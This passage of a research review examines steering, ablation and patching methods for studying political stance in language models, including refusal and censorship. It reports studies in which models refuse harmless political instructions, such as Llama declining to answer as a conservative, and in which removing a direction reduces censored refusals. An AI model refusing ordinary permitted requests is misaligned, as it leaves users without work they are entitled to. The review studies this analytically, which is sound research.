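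Prompts without an explicit political subject gave mixed results. When asked where to move in the United States, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam describes replies about cars and home energy as unaffected, but only the energy replies were nearly identical. The car replies differed, though without a partisan pattern. The model recommended a Honda CR-V when steered left and listed a Tesla and a Toyota Prius when steered right.

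Tam's examples of these patterns show that the direction can reverse an answer, but Tam doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably it does so. Some examples go against the intended direction. When steered rightward, the model called packing the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump" and then argued that adding judges would be constitutional.

### One direction, different effects on different tasks

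A direction that changes what a model writes may not have the same effect on its other political judgements. Zhang steered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B along directions similar to those of Kim and colleagues and gave them three tasks. In the first, the steered models labelled each of 240 statements as liberal, conservative or neutral. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress.

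Llama 2 labelled most statements conservative when steered to the left and liberal when steered to the right. Zhang attributes this to a shift in the model's own reference point, which makes everything else look further toward the opposite side. Qwen mostly behaved the same way, but Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered to the left.

The correlations between the strength of the push and the average label reach 0.99 in absolute value, but each is calculated from only seven averages, one per strength. They measure how steadily the labels moved, not how far. With seven points, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 in absolute value to pass the usual significance test. For Llama 3.1, the results with 8, 64 and 96 heads pass, and all three have the same sign. The apparent reversal with 32 heads (0.55 in absolute value) doesn't pass, so it could be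 noise. The difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 is better supported.

For the second task, the models had to say whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. In the liberal role, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. In the conservative role, steering Llama 3.1 had the expected effect, but pushing Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often. Qwen's answers barely changed.

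Zhang suggests that voting may depend on something other than the liberal–conservative direction, or that alignment training makes models resist steering on elections. In a 2026 thesis covering the same experiments, Zhang adds that the instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative may already push the model so far that steering adds little. A simpler possibility is that steering changes the answer margin without changing which candidate the model names, which these results would miss because they count only the named candidate. Measuring the margin without an assigned role would help separate these explanations.

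In the third task, Llama 2 was asked to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 judged the results. A leftward push produced fluent but partisan text, such as a statement on transgender rights that gained a reference to "systemic oppression". A rightward push also moved the labels in the intended direction, but the sample rewrite became incoherent. So equal pushes in opposite directions don't necessarily have equivalent effects, and a study that reports only the average political rating could count incoherent text as moderate.

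### Why a label may not predict the effect

Researchers usually label a dictionary feature by the texts that activate it, but steering adds the feature's direction to the model's activations. An autoencoder learns one set of weights that determines when the feature is active and a separate set that determines its direction. The effect of adding that direction on the answer depends on the model's later layers.

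In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They scored features on both and found that few scored high on both. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and matched methods that learn from labelled data. A researcher who picks a "pro-life" feature by looking at the texts that activate it most may therefore have found a good detector of pro-life language that has little effect on the model's output when added. If steering with such a feature fails, that is weak evidence about whether the model has a pro-life representation elsewhere.

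Steering a feature can also shift answers in an unexpected direction. Increasing the steering factor on Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. More attention to the subject of gender bias may lead to more stereotyped answers.

Ronge and colleagues found features in public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B whose effects did not match their labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the word fragment "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so the feature's effect matched its activity but not its label. The political equivalent would be a feature labelled "pro-life" that actually tracks a word such as "unborn". In another case, steering with a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport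 from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

Increasing the steering strength can even change the kind of effect a feature has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing a label at one strength covers only one cell of a larger grid. They varied the strength and compared single features, groups of features and random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the texts that most activated one feature contained disclaimers such as "as an AI". Subtracting a moderate amount of this feature lowered the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label. It also had an effect that could not be expected from the label, raising the share of replies written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%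 while the text stayed coherent.

Such clean switches may be rare. In Qwen3 1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found one that was only partly coherent, and a screen of the 50 top-ranked features turned up no others. They also found that standard checks for broken text, which look for repeated words and very short replies, can miss incoherence. In some conditions, these checks detected no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Researchers who use strong steering in political studies should therefore check whether a reply still makes sense before rating its politics.

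### Controls for a steering experiment

A steering effect is more convincing if adding other vectors of the same size doesn't produce it. The most basic comparison is a *random direction*. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given political direction, so it tests for general disruption. It is a lenient control, as it is in erasure experiments.

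Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment shows why it is useful to compare a feature's effect with the effects of both random directions and other features. When they subtracted three related features at once in Qwen, 7 of 72 replies contained meaningless placeholder codes, such as a soup recipe that called for "Tomato Vc. 100+". Fifty random directions that distorted the activations to a similar degree produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 replies, though they also removed about a third of the variety in the model's words. The researchers then tried five other groups of three features, which were active on ordinary text and changed the activations by an equal amount. None of these 360 replies contained the codes, although many were damaged in other ways. This result, combined with the random directions, is much stronger evidence that the codes are specific to the original three features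 than the random directions alone.

The equivalent test for a pro-life feature is to compare it with *subject features* such as pregnancy, health and law, steered by the same amount. If adding the pregnancy feature raises anti-abortion choices nearly as much as adding the pro-life feature, the pro-life feature's effect may come from drawing attention to pregnancy.

Asking a question again with its wording reversed separates a political shift from a general push towards "Yes". In an invented example, steering with a pro-life feature raises the log-probability of "Yes" relative to "No" by 1.5 on "Should abortion be banned?" and by 0.9 on "Should abortion be legal?" A change of political position should raise it on the first question and lower it on the second. If the push towards "Yes" and the push towards the anti-abortion side add together, the first is half the sum of the two measurements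 (1.2) and the second is half their difference (0.3). A study that asked only the first question would have reported an effect of 1.5, five times the political part.

Testing *unrelated issues* shows how specific the effect is, and testing *several strengths* shows whether it grows steadily from low strengths or appears only once the text starts to break down. The table shows which of these controls each study used, with a dash where the study's main text reports none.

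| Study | Random directions | Comparison features or heads | Reversed wording | Unrelated questions | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Other features among the 29 | – | Other political issue, general knowledge | Several, from −5 to 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | – | Heads in late layers | – | – | Seven |
| Zhang | – | – | – | – | Three to seven, by task |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Three |
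| Tam | – | – | – | Everyday questions | 15–30% of activation length |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (not political) | 50 | Five matched groups | – | Recipes, car repair | Five or more |

Anthropic's list includes features that could serve as comparisons, such as one for Asian food, but the study doesn't discuss their effects on political answers. The list has no feature for pregnancy or abortion as a subject. Gurgurov and colleagues used 11 versions of the instructions to test robustness to phrasing, but they didn't reverse the political statements.

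The lack of random-direction controls is a smaller problem for Kim and colleagues' results, because general disruption would be unlikely to move statements in the predicted direction on all nine issues. It is a more serious concern for Tam's everyday prompts, where almost any large push might change which cars or cities the model names. The lack of subject-feature controls matters for all five political studies, because without them a researcher can't tell how much of an effect comes from the political position rather than the subject.

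### Moving an answer and explaining it

Even a perfectly controlled steering effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. For small pushes, the change in the answer margin is roughly

steering effect ≈ α × s

where α is the size of the push and s is the sensitivity, the change in the margin per unit along the direction. The feature's contribution to the difference between two ordinary prompts is roughly

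natural contribution ≈ Δz × s

where Δz is the difference in the feature's value between those prompts. Suppose s is 0.1. A push of 20 units moves the margin by 2.0, which could easily reverse an answer. If the feature's value differs by only 0.5 between a progressive and a conservative user's prompt, it accounts for just 0.05 of the difference between the replies. The steering experiment measures s, and the researcher chooses α, so neither reveals Δz.

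The pushes in political studies are probably far larger than natural differences. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 35 at layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the length at layer 18 is similar, Tam's smallest push was about 5 units. In Tam's other paper, the average Republican and Democratic tweets were 0.17 apart on the same axis, so the push was about 30 times the gap between the parties. This comparison is rough because the average of 35 includes formatting tokens, which can have unusually large activations. If the usual length were a third of that, the push would still be about ten times the gap. The simple formula may also fail for pushes this large, as Che and Li's results with unknown names suggest.

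A feature can contribute nothing to a model's ordinary answers even when steering with it changes them. In the aligned Llama model, Tam's abortion-and-guns feature was inactive on all 84 test prompts. Adding it might well change the reply to an abortion question, but the feature cannot explain the model's reply without steering. Similarly, if Anthropic's pro-life feature is inactive on questions about immigration, it plays no part in Claude's ordinary answers to them, even though steering with it moved those answers by 21.6 points.

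## Ablation experiments: does the answer depend on the feature?

An ablation experiment removes a feature and checks whether the answer changes. This comes closer than steering to showing what produced the answer, because removing a feature the model wasn't using changes nothing. But removal can also damage the model in ways unrelated to politics, and the political studies so far have done little to rule this out.

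### What each method puts in the feature's place

As described earlier, ablation can set a feature to zero (*zero ablation*) or to its average over some collection of texts (*mean ablation*). *Directional ablation* does the same to the projection onto a direction. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in open models, removes the projection with the rule

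h′ = h − α(h·v)v

where v is a direction of length one and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the projection becomes zero. Larger values go past removal, because the new projection is (1 − α) times the old one. With α = 2 it changes sign, and with α = 8 it is seven times as large as before and points the other way. Frank tried values from 2 to 20 on one model, so those runs were closer to steering than to ablation.

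Each method depends on an assumption about what activation is normal. Zero is normal for a dictionary feature that is inactive on most tokens. Shan and Mueller (2025) argue in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that, with a well-trained dictionary, setting features to zero is equivalent to setting activations to their average. That seems reasonable for rarely active features. It is much less reasonable for Tam's formal-prose feature, because its activation averaged 1.2 across ordinary prompts and zero would be unusual for it.

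Setting a feature to zero can also fail to make a text politically neutral. In the earlier example, a model has a single reading that is 3 for anti-abortion texts, 1 for pro-choice texts and 0 for everything else. Zero ablation doesn't make an abortion text neutral here, because zero lies beyond the pro-choice value. Mean ablation sets the reading to 2, halfway between the sides, if the researcher averages over equal numbers of texts from each side, but to nearly 0 if the average covers text of all kinds. Directional ablation with α = 1 has the same problem as zero ablation, and it also assumes that the property lies along one direction.

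Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. For a pair of prompts from opposite classes, let m be the midpoint between the feature's two values and Δ the partner prompt's value minus this prompt's value. Replacing the feature's value with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt as it was, 0 makes it neutral, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the abortion example, setting the reading to zero gives the anti-abortion text a dose of −2 and the pro-choice text a dose of +2, so both look more pro-choice than any real text. Setting the reading to 2 gives both a dose of 0, which makes them neutral. Ahmad and colleagues found that in real models, zero and mean ablation can both give values outside the range that ordinary prompts produce, and the dose varies from one pair to the next.

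### Kabir's removal of 71 features

In *When Models Refuse* (2025, revised June 2026), Kabir used ablation to investigate whether models refuse harmless political instructions because they are following a safety rule or because they lack the features needed to comply. Kabir compared the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 two-option questions covering 12 topics, taken from an Anthropic collection designed to detect liberal answers. Kabir used 874 of the questions to find features and steering directions, and the other 126 for testing.

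The models answered the test questions in nine conditions, combining three personas (their own, a liberal and a conservative) with three kinds of context (no arguments, liberal arguments or conservative arguments). In the persona conditions, the models were told to answer only "A" or "B", and Kabir counted a reply that gave no answer as a refusal. Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics, while Gemma rarely did. Steering could also lower Gemma's probability of a liberal answer further than Llama's, from nearly 100% to 45% for Gemma but only from 96% to 80% for Llama.

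Kabir then looked for an explanation in published feature dictionaries, one for each model, with about 131,000 features each. Across the 126 test statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. These counts include every feature that was active on a political statement, so many of what Kabir calls political features presumably represent grammar, punctuation or the topic. A stricter rule kept only features that were more active with one of the two answers than with the other, which left 71 in Gemma and 16 in Llama.

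The dictionaries may also account for part of the 7.3 ratio. The number of features a dictionary activates at once is partly a training choice; Tam's, for example, has a limit of 64. Kabir points out that the two dictionaries are the same size and learned from similar kinds of text, but they come from different families, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which use different training methods. Counting active features on recipes or car manuals would be a simple check. If Gemma had seven times as many there too, the ratio would not be evidence of a difference specific to politics.

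Kabir set the 71 Gemma features to zero and repeated the questions that came with arguments. Gemma had refused almost nothing before the ablation, but afterwards refusals rose sharply on most topics. Kabir shows this increase only in a chart and gives no rates in the text. The edited model often gave generic, cautious replies. Less often, it failed to follow the instructions, which Kabir concedes may reflect some loss of ability.

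### Does refusal mean that something is missing?

Kabir concludes that refusal can come from a lack of capability, and that Llama's refusals do. The ablation supports the general claim to some extent, because removing features from Gemma made it refuse more. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about Llama, which may refuse for reasons other than lacking those features.

There is also direct evidence that Llama can represent conservative positions, since the same model wrote fluent conservative arguments when Tam steered it to the right. The claim that it lacks the internal features therefore looks too strong. Llama could still be worse than Gemma at Kabir's task, because a strict choice between A and B makes different demands from Tam's open prompts.

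Frank reports that GLM-Z1, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China. In Chinese, it refused some questions on the same topics, including Tiananmen and Hong Kong. The model evidently had the knowledge to answer the questions it refused.

The answer margin could help separate the two explanations in Llama, which Kabir's refusal counts can't distinguish. Even when a model refuses, it assigns some probability to "A" and some to "B". If Llama is suppressing a conservative answer that it can work out, the margin under the conservative persona should still favour that answer. If it can't work out the answer, the margin should be near zero or unrelated to the persona.

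### Damage, subject and side

Kabir does not report ablating random sets of 71 features, or features for apolitical subjects such as health or law. The study also includes no factual questions and does not test whether the edited model still writes normally. General damage to the model could therefore still explain the result. A confused chat model may well produce a cautious refusal, and Kabir's scoring would also count a reply too muddled to contain an answer as a refusal.

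The coherent replies are some evidence that the edit didn't simply break the model, since a badly broken model would more likely write nonsense. But the edit could still have removed subject knowledge. If some of the 71 features represent taxation or abortion as a subject, the edited model may no longer understand the question well enough to answer it.

An ablation can also make a model refuse more often without changing which side it takes. In an invented example, a model gives 60 conservative answers, 38 liberal answers and 2 refusals out of 100. After an ablation, it gives 36 conservative answers, 23 liberal answers and 41 refusals. Excluding refusals, 61% of the answers are conservative both before and after the ablation. The features in this example affect whether the model answers, but there is no sign that they affect which side it takes.

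Kabir selected the 71 features because they were more active with one answer than with the other. If they carry the position, removing them should shift the remaining answers toward the other side, but Kabir reports only the change in refusals. On that evidence, they look more like features that enable the model to answer than features that mediate its position.

### Tam's uneven results

Tam used directional ablation instead, removing the projection onto the partisan direction at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The test covered the same 150 prompts as the steering experiment, and Tam gives five examples:

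| Prompt | Completion after ablation | Apparent slant |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate, with a short biography | Neutral |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Help low-paid workers but risk job losses | Balanced |
| Medicare for All would | Be a step back for patient care and doctors' autonomy | Conservative |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Cause a public health crisis | Liberal |
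| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for American democracy | Conservative |

The last label is debatable. Tam describes that completion as left-leaning, but in recent American politics the opponents of adding seats to the court are mostly conservatives. The completion also has an invented byline for Jonathan Turley, a legal commentator, so removing the partisan direction didn't stop the model from fabricating sources.

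Tam offers three explanations for the slant that remains, which could all be true. The model's lean may be spread throughout its weights, so that no single direction contains it. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the ablation removes only one. Later layers may also rebuild the signal from other information. Tam concludes that the ablation weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality.

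The second explanation is plausible, because removing one probe's direction usually leaves some party information behind, as in the earlier example with party and formality. The researcher can easily test it by using LEACE instead. If the slant survived LEACE, the researcher could train probes on later layers of the edited model to see whether party information returns.

A fourth possibility is that the ablation did very little. Tam's examples include no completions from the unedited model, and "represents Vermont in the U.S. Senate" is a natural way to continue the sentence about Sanders. In Tam's other paper, the average projection on 84 prompts was only 0.169, while the smallest steering push was about 5 units by the rough estimate given earlier. If the 150 prompts are similar, the ablation was around a thirtieth of the size of that push. Such a small edit would be unlikely to make the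 text neutral, and the result may mean only that this direction contributes little to the model's ordinary answers.

### Better controls from grammar and demographic bias

A study of grammar shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. They set the features that were most active on the ungrammatical sentences to zero, then did this with random sets of the same number of features. They drew the random sets from features whose activity also differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which makes them a demanding control.

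They required a set of features to pass three tests at the same layer:

- Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more likely than removing a random set does.
- Grammatical sentences keep almost the same probability.
- The effect on ungrammatical sentences is larger than the effect on grammatical ones.

Depending on the model, 6 to 13 phenomena passed the first test with a statistically significant result, but only one passed all three, and only in GPT-2. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 is a typical failure. Removing the selected features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while removing the random set lowered it by 0.02. But removing the selected features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so these features mostly affected the probability the model assigned to sentences in general. Hardy and Padó acknowledge that the method of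 choosing features may be partly responsible for the failures, but a study with only the first test would have reported success in almost every case.

Shan and Mueller asked whether removing a model's stereotypes also removes its ability to recognise demographic groups. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B lists of names or professions and told it to assign a race, gender or education level to each. Matching names to groups was the control task, since a useful edit should reduce stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising groups from names. They measured bias by how far the model's labels departed from an even split for race and gender, and from official American statistics for education.

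They selected the top 100 features per layer in two ways. *Attribution* estimates how much each feature contributes to the probability of the answer, and *correlation* measures how closely its activity tracks a demographic label. The two lists had quite different effects when Shan and Mueller set their features to zero:

| Features removed | Change in bias about professions | Change in name recognition |
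|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by correlation (from the profession task) | Little improvement | −14.5% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | – |
| Education, by correlation | About −31% | – |

The 75.5% increase occurred because the model, after losing the features that contributed most to its answers, defaulted to "Bachelor's degree" for many professions, whatever they required. Gemma's generic refusals in Kabir's experiment may also be default replies. An ablation can thus change the answers in a consistent way even if the removed features did not represent that change.

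The features with the highest attribution mostly responded to formal language, technical terms and academic prose rather than to demographic groups. Researchers who use attribution to choose features in a political study might find the same thing, and should check whether their "stance" features respond to register instead.

### A political version of the experiment

A political study could combine these controls by separately removing pregnancy features, law features, stance features and random sets of features. After each removal, the model would answer abortion questions for a progressive and a conservative user, as in the invented example at the start. It would also answer factual questions about the same subject, such as how long a pregnancy lasts or what year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The table shows what an ideal result might look like. The gap is the progressive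 margin minus the conservative one.

| Features removed | Margin, progressive user | Margin, conservative user | Gap | Pregnancy facts correct | Legal facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 90% |
| Pregnancy | +0.4 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 60% | 88% |
| Law | +1.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 | 94% | 55% |
| Stance | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 95% | 90% |
| Random set | +1.9 | −1.0 | 2.9 | 94% | 89% |

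As in the earlier example, removing the pregnancy features and removing the stance features have almost the same effect on the answer to the progressive user, but only removing the stance features closes most of the gap between users. The factual questions show what the other removals damaged. If removing the supposed stance features also lowered the factual scores, those features might represent the subject rather than the stance.

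The model's prediction error on unrelated text would measure fluency. The researcher should also report refusals separately from the side the model takes, and ask each question with its wording reversed, because ablation, like steering, can make "Yes" more likely.

Random control sets should match the target features in activity as well as number, because 71 rarely active features are a weak comparison for 71 frequently active ones. In a study described below, Cho and colleagues chose control features whose average activation was within a factor of two of the target's. Frank used random directions and directions for sentiment and formality as controls. Across five models, removing these directions changed the rate at which the models declined political questions by at most 8.3 percentage points, much less than Frank reports for the political direction.

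The same study also checked replies for factual errors, which a count of refusals alone would have missed. In three of four models, removing the political direction produced no replies about the wrong historical event. In Qwen3 8B, 39% of the replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave a wrong date. Frank infers that this model stores the facts and the censorship signal together. But those replies came from runs with α between 2 and 20, so overshooting may have caused some of the errors.

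Results based on few questions can also be unreliable. Frank first screened commercial and open models with 8 prompts per condition and found apparent censorship in many of them, but most of these effects disappeared with 32 prompts. Abortion accounts for only 3.7% of Kabir's questions, or about five of the 126 in the test set, so any result for that topic alone would be fragile.

### Why removing a real cause may change little

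Besides overstating how much an answer depends on a feature, an ablation can understate it, because other parts of the model may make up for what the researcher removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the preference for "Mary", but removing them lowers the margin between the two names by only about a tenth, from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop understates their role because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution when the three are removed, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

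Ablating heads one at a time can't reliably find such backups, because a backup that does nothing until it is needed looks just like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the growth depended on which heads were removed.

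Ahmad and colleagues challenge the idea that backups wake up at all. They studied how four models, including Gemma 2 9B, judge statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons per model that carry about half of the total effect. They then varied the strength of this signal gradually and measured the response of 81 components further on. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed along a straight line:

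contribution = baseline + γλ

Here λ is the dose defined above, and γ is a fixed slope for each component. In 52 cases the slope was negative, meaning the component pushes against the main signal. These *counterweights* already operate in the unedited model, and removing the signal releases them. Gong and colleagues saw a gradual response as they removed more heads, which fits this account fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one kind of question with a one-word answer, so it is unclear how far the rule extends to political replies.

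Ablating a feature measures its effect after any later components have counteracted it. Suppose a stance feature adds 1.0 to the answer margin, and a later component subtracts 0.6 in response. Removing the feature also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.4. That figure correctly measures how much the margin would change without the feature, but it understates the feature's direct effect.

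The choice of dictionary also affects whether removing a feature changes the output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features that each respond to a single word and checked whether the word kept roughly its rank among the model's predictions at that layer. With Llama Scope, it did for 96–98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62–71%. Kabir compared these same two families. Because Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models, the difference may come partly from the models, and features for single words may not behave like political ones. Still, if removing Kabir's 16 Llama features changed nothing, redundancy would be an obvious possible explanation.

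A researcher who suspects compensation can remove the stance features as a group and then measure which other features have become more important. Another option is to hold later components at their original values during the removal, so that those components can't compensate. When Gong and colleagues froze the known backup heads this way, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The same method would help test Tam's third explanation, that the slant remaining after ablation at layer 18 comes from later layers compensating for the loss. If so, freezing the responsible components should reduce the slant.

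## Swapping internal values between matched prompts

In a steering or ablation experiment, the researcher decides what value a feature takes, and the model might never compute that value itself. Patching copies the value from a run on a second prompt, so the size of the edit is the natural difference between the two prompts. A mediator is defined by such a difference, which is why patching comes closer than the other methods to testing for one directly. (The copied value is natural, but its combination with the rest of the first run may not be.)

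### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms used in patching experiments come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In one example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 92.6 here.

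For political answers, subtracting answer margins is simpler. Let m(x, z) be the margin when the prompt is x and the feature has the value z. The feature has the value z₀ on the original prompt x₀ and z₁ on the changed prompt x₁.

total effect = m(x₁, z₁) − m(x₀, z₀)

indirect effect = m(x₀, z₁) − m(x₀, z₀)

direct effect = m(x₁, z₀) − m(x₀, z₀)

In an invented example, one prompt reads "Anna supports legal abortion. Should abortion be legal?" and the other replaces "supports" with "opposes". The table gives the answer margin, "Yes" minus "No", for each combination of prompt and stance feature.

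| | Stance feature from "supports" | Stance feature from "opposes" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with "supports" | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Prompt with "opposes" | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Changing the word moves the margin from 1.2 to −0.8, a total effect of −2.0. Patching only the stance feature gives a margin of 0.0, so its indirect effect is −1.2. Changing the word while holding the stance feature at its old value gives 0.1, a direct effect of −1.1. Patching only a legality feature gives 1.1, an indirect effect of −0.1.

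The stance feature's indirect and direct effects add up to −2.3, while the total effect is −2.0, because changing the feature has less effect once the rest of the model has changed. Copying the new value into the "supports" prompt lowers the margin by 1.2. On the "opposes" prompt, where other features already represent Anna's opposition, the same change lowers it by only 0.9, from 0.1 to −0.8. Adding this −0.9 to the direct effect of −1.1 gives the total of −2.0. This overlap could arise if two features carry the same information and later layers respond less to the second.

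So the stance feature mediates 60% of the total effect by one calculation and 45% by the other, and both are valid. A researcher who patches in only one direction will get only one of these numbers.

Vig and colleagues found little interaction of this kind for attention heads, where the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. But in GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3, which they describe as synergy between neurons. Much of this difference could arise because effects that add on a log scale multiply on a ratio scale. If 100 neurons each raised the logarithm of the ratio by 0.047, their separate effects would sum to about 4.8, while their joint effect would be about 109. The answer margin avoids this problem because it is already on a log scale.

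Before looking for a mediator, a researcher should also check that the total effect comes from the stated view and not just from adding a sentence. Törnberg and Schimmel included this control in their experiment on the asker's identity. Unlike the conservative introduction, an introduction from a university researcher auditing AI barely changed how often the models were closer to Democrats. The change was at most 5 percentage points in any model.

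### Features that both prompts share

The model may need the legality feature to answer, even though patching it has a small effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) say that a patch has an effect only if the two prompts differ along the patched direction and later parts of the model respond to that direction. Both of Anna's prompts ask about the law, so the legality feature fails the first condition, as the pregnancy feature did in the earlier example.

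To test whether the model needs the subject feature, the researcher has to pair prompts on different subjects, such as Anna's abortion prompt and one about legal gambling. Copying the pregnancy feature's value from the gambling prompt into the abortion prompt is in effect an ablation, except that the model itself computed the replacement value. Even a large effect would show only that this is an enabling feature, not that it mediates the position.

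### Estimating thousands of effects at once

An exact patch requires a separate run for each feature, which is slow with a dictionary of 32,768 features or more. *Attribution patching* replaces the runs with a gradient:

indirect effect ≈ (∂m/∂z) × (z₁ − z₀)

This is the earlier formula for a feature's natural contribution, with the sensitivity calculated as a gradient instead of estimated by steering. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every feature using only one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training.

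The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at the rate it has at z₀. Suppose a later neuron responds to a stance feature only above a value of 1, then adds one unit to the margin for every further unit of the feature. If the feature goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2.0, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 0 is zero. The approximation could therefore miss features that affect the margin only above a threshold.

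*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and exact effects for dictionary features. The estimates were generally accurate but too small in the early residual stream and in the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values gave much more accurate estimates. In the example above, seven of the ten points lie beyond the threshold, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The researcher can use either approximation to shorten the list, then patch the remaining features to measure their exact effects.

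### Separating gender from profession

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find *sparse feature circuits*, small networks of dictionary features that account for a particular behaviour. They kept the features with large indirect effects, then estimated which of them influence one another. They also kept the part of the activation that the dictionary misses as an error term in the circuit, so the method does not assume that the dictionary is complete.

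They tested the method on grammar, using pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison overstates how compact the feature circuits are, because each error term is a whole list of numbers while a neuron is a single number, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

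Their second application is closer to the political problem. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

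To find out what the classifier relied on, Marks and colleagues computed its circuit, which had 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. They read the texts that activated each feature and the output tokens it made more likely, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to gendered pronouns or names. The table shows the effect of setting the irrelevant features to zero. The gender columns show how often the classifier's choice matched the person's gender, which would ideally be 50% of the time.

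| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

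This result is impressive because gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the training data. It was possible because the dictionary had separate features for each. A political study could have the same problem if all its anti-abortion texts were formal briefs and all its pro-choice texts were casual posts. If the dictionary has separate features for formality and position, a researcher could remove the formality features and test whether a classifier can still distinguish the two positions.

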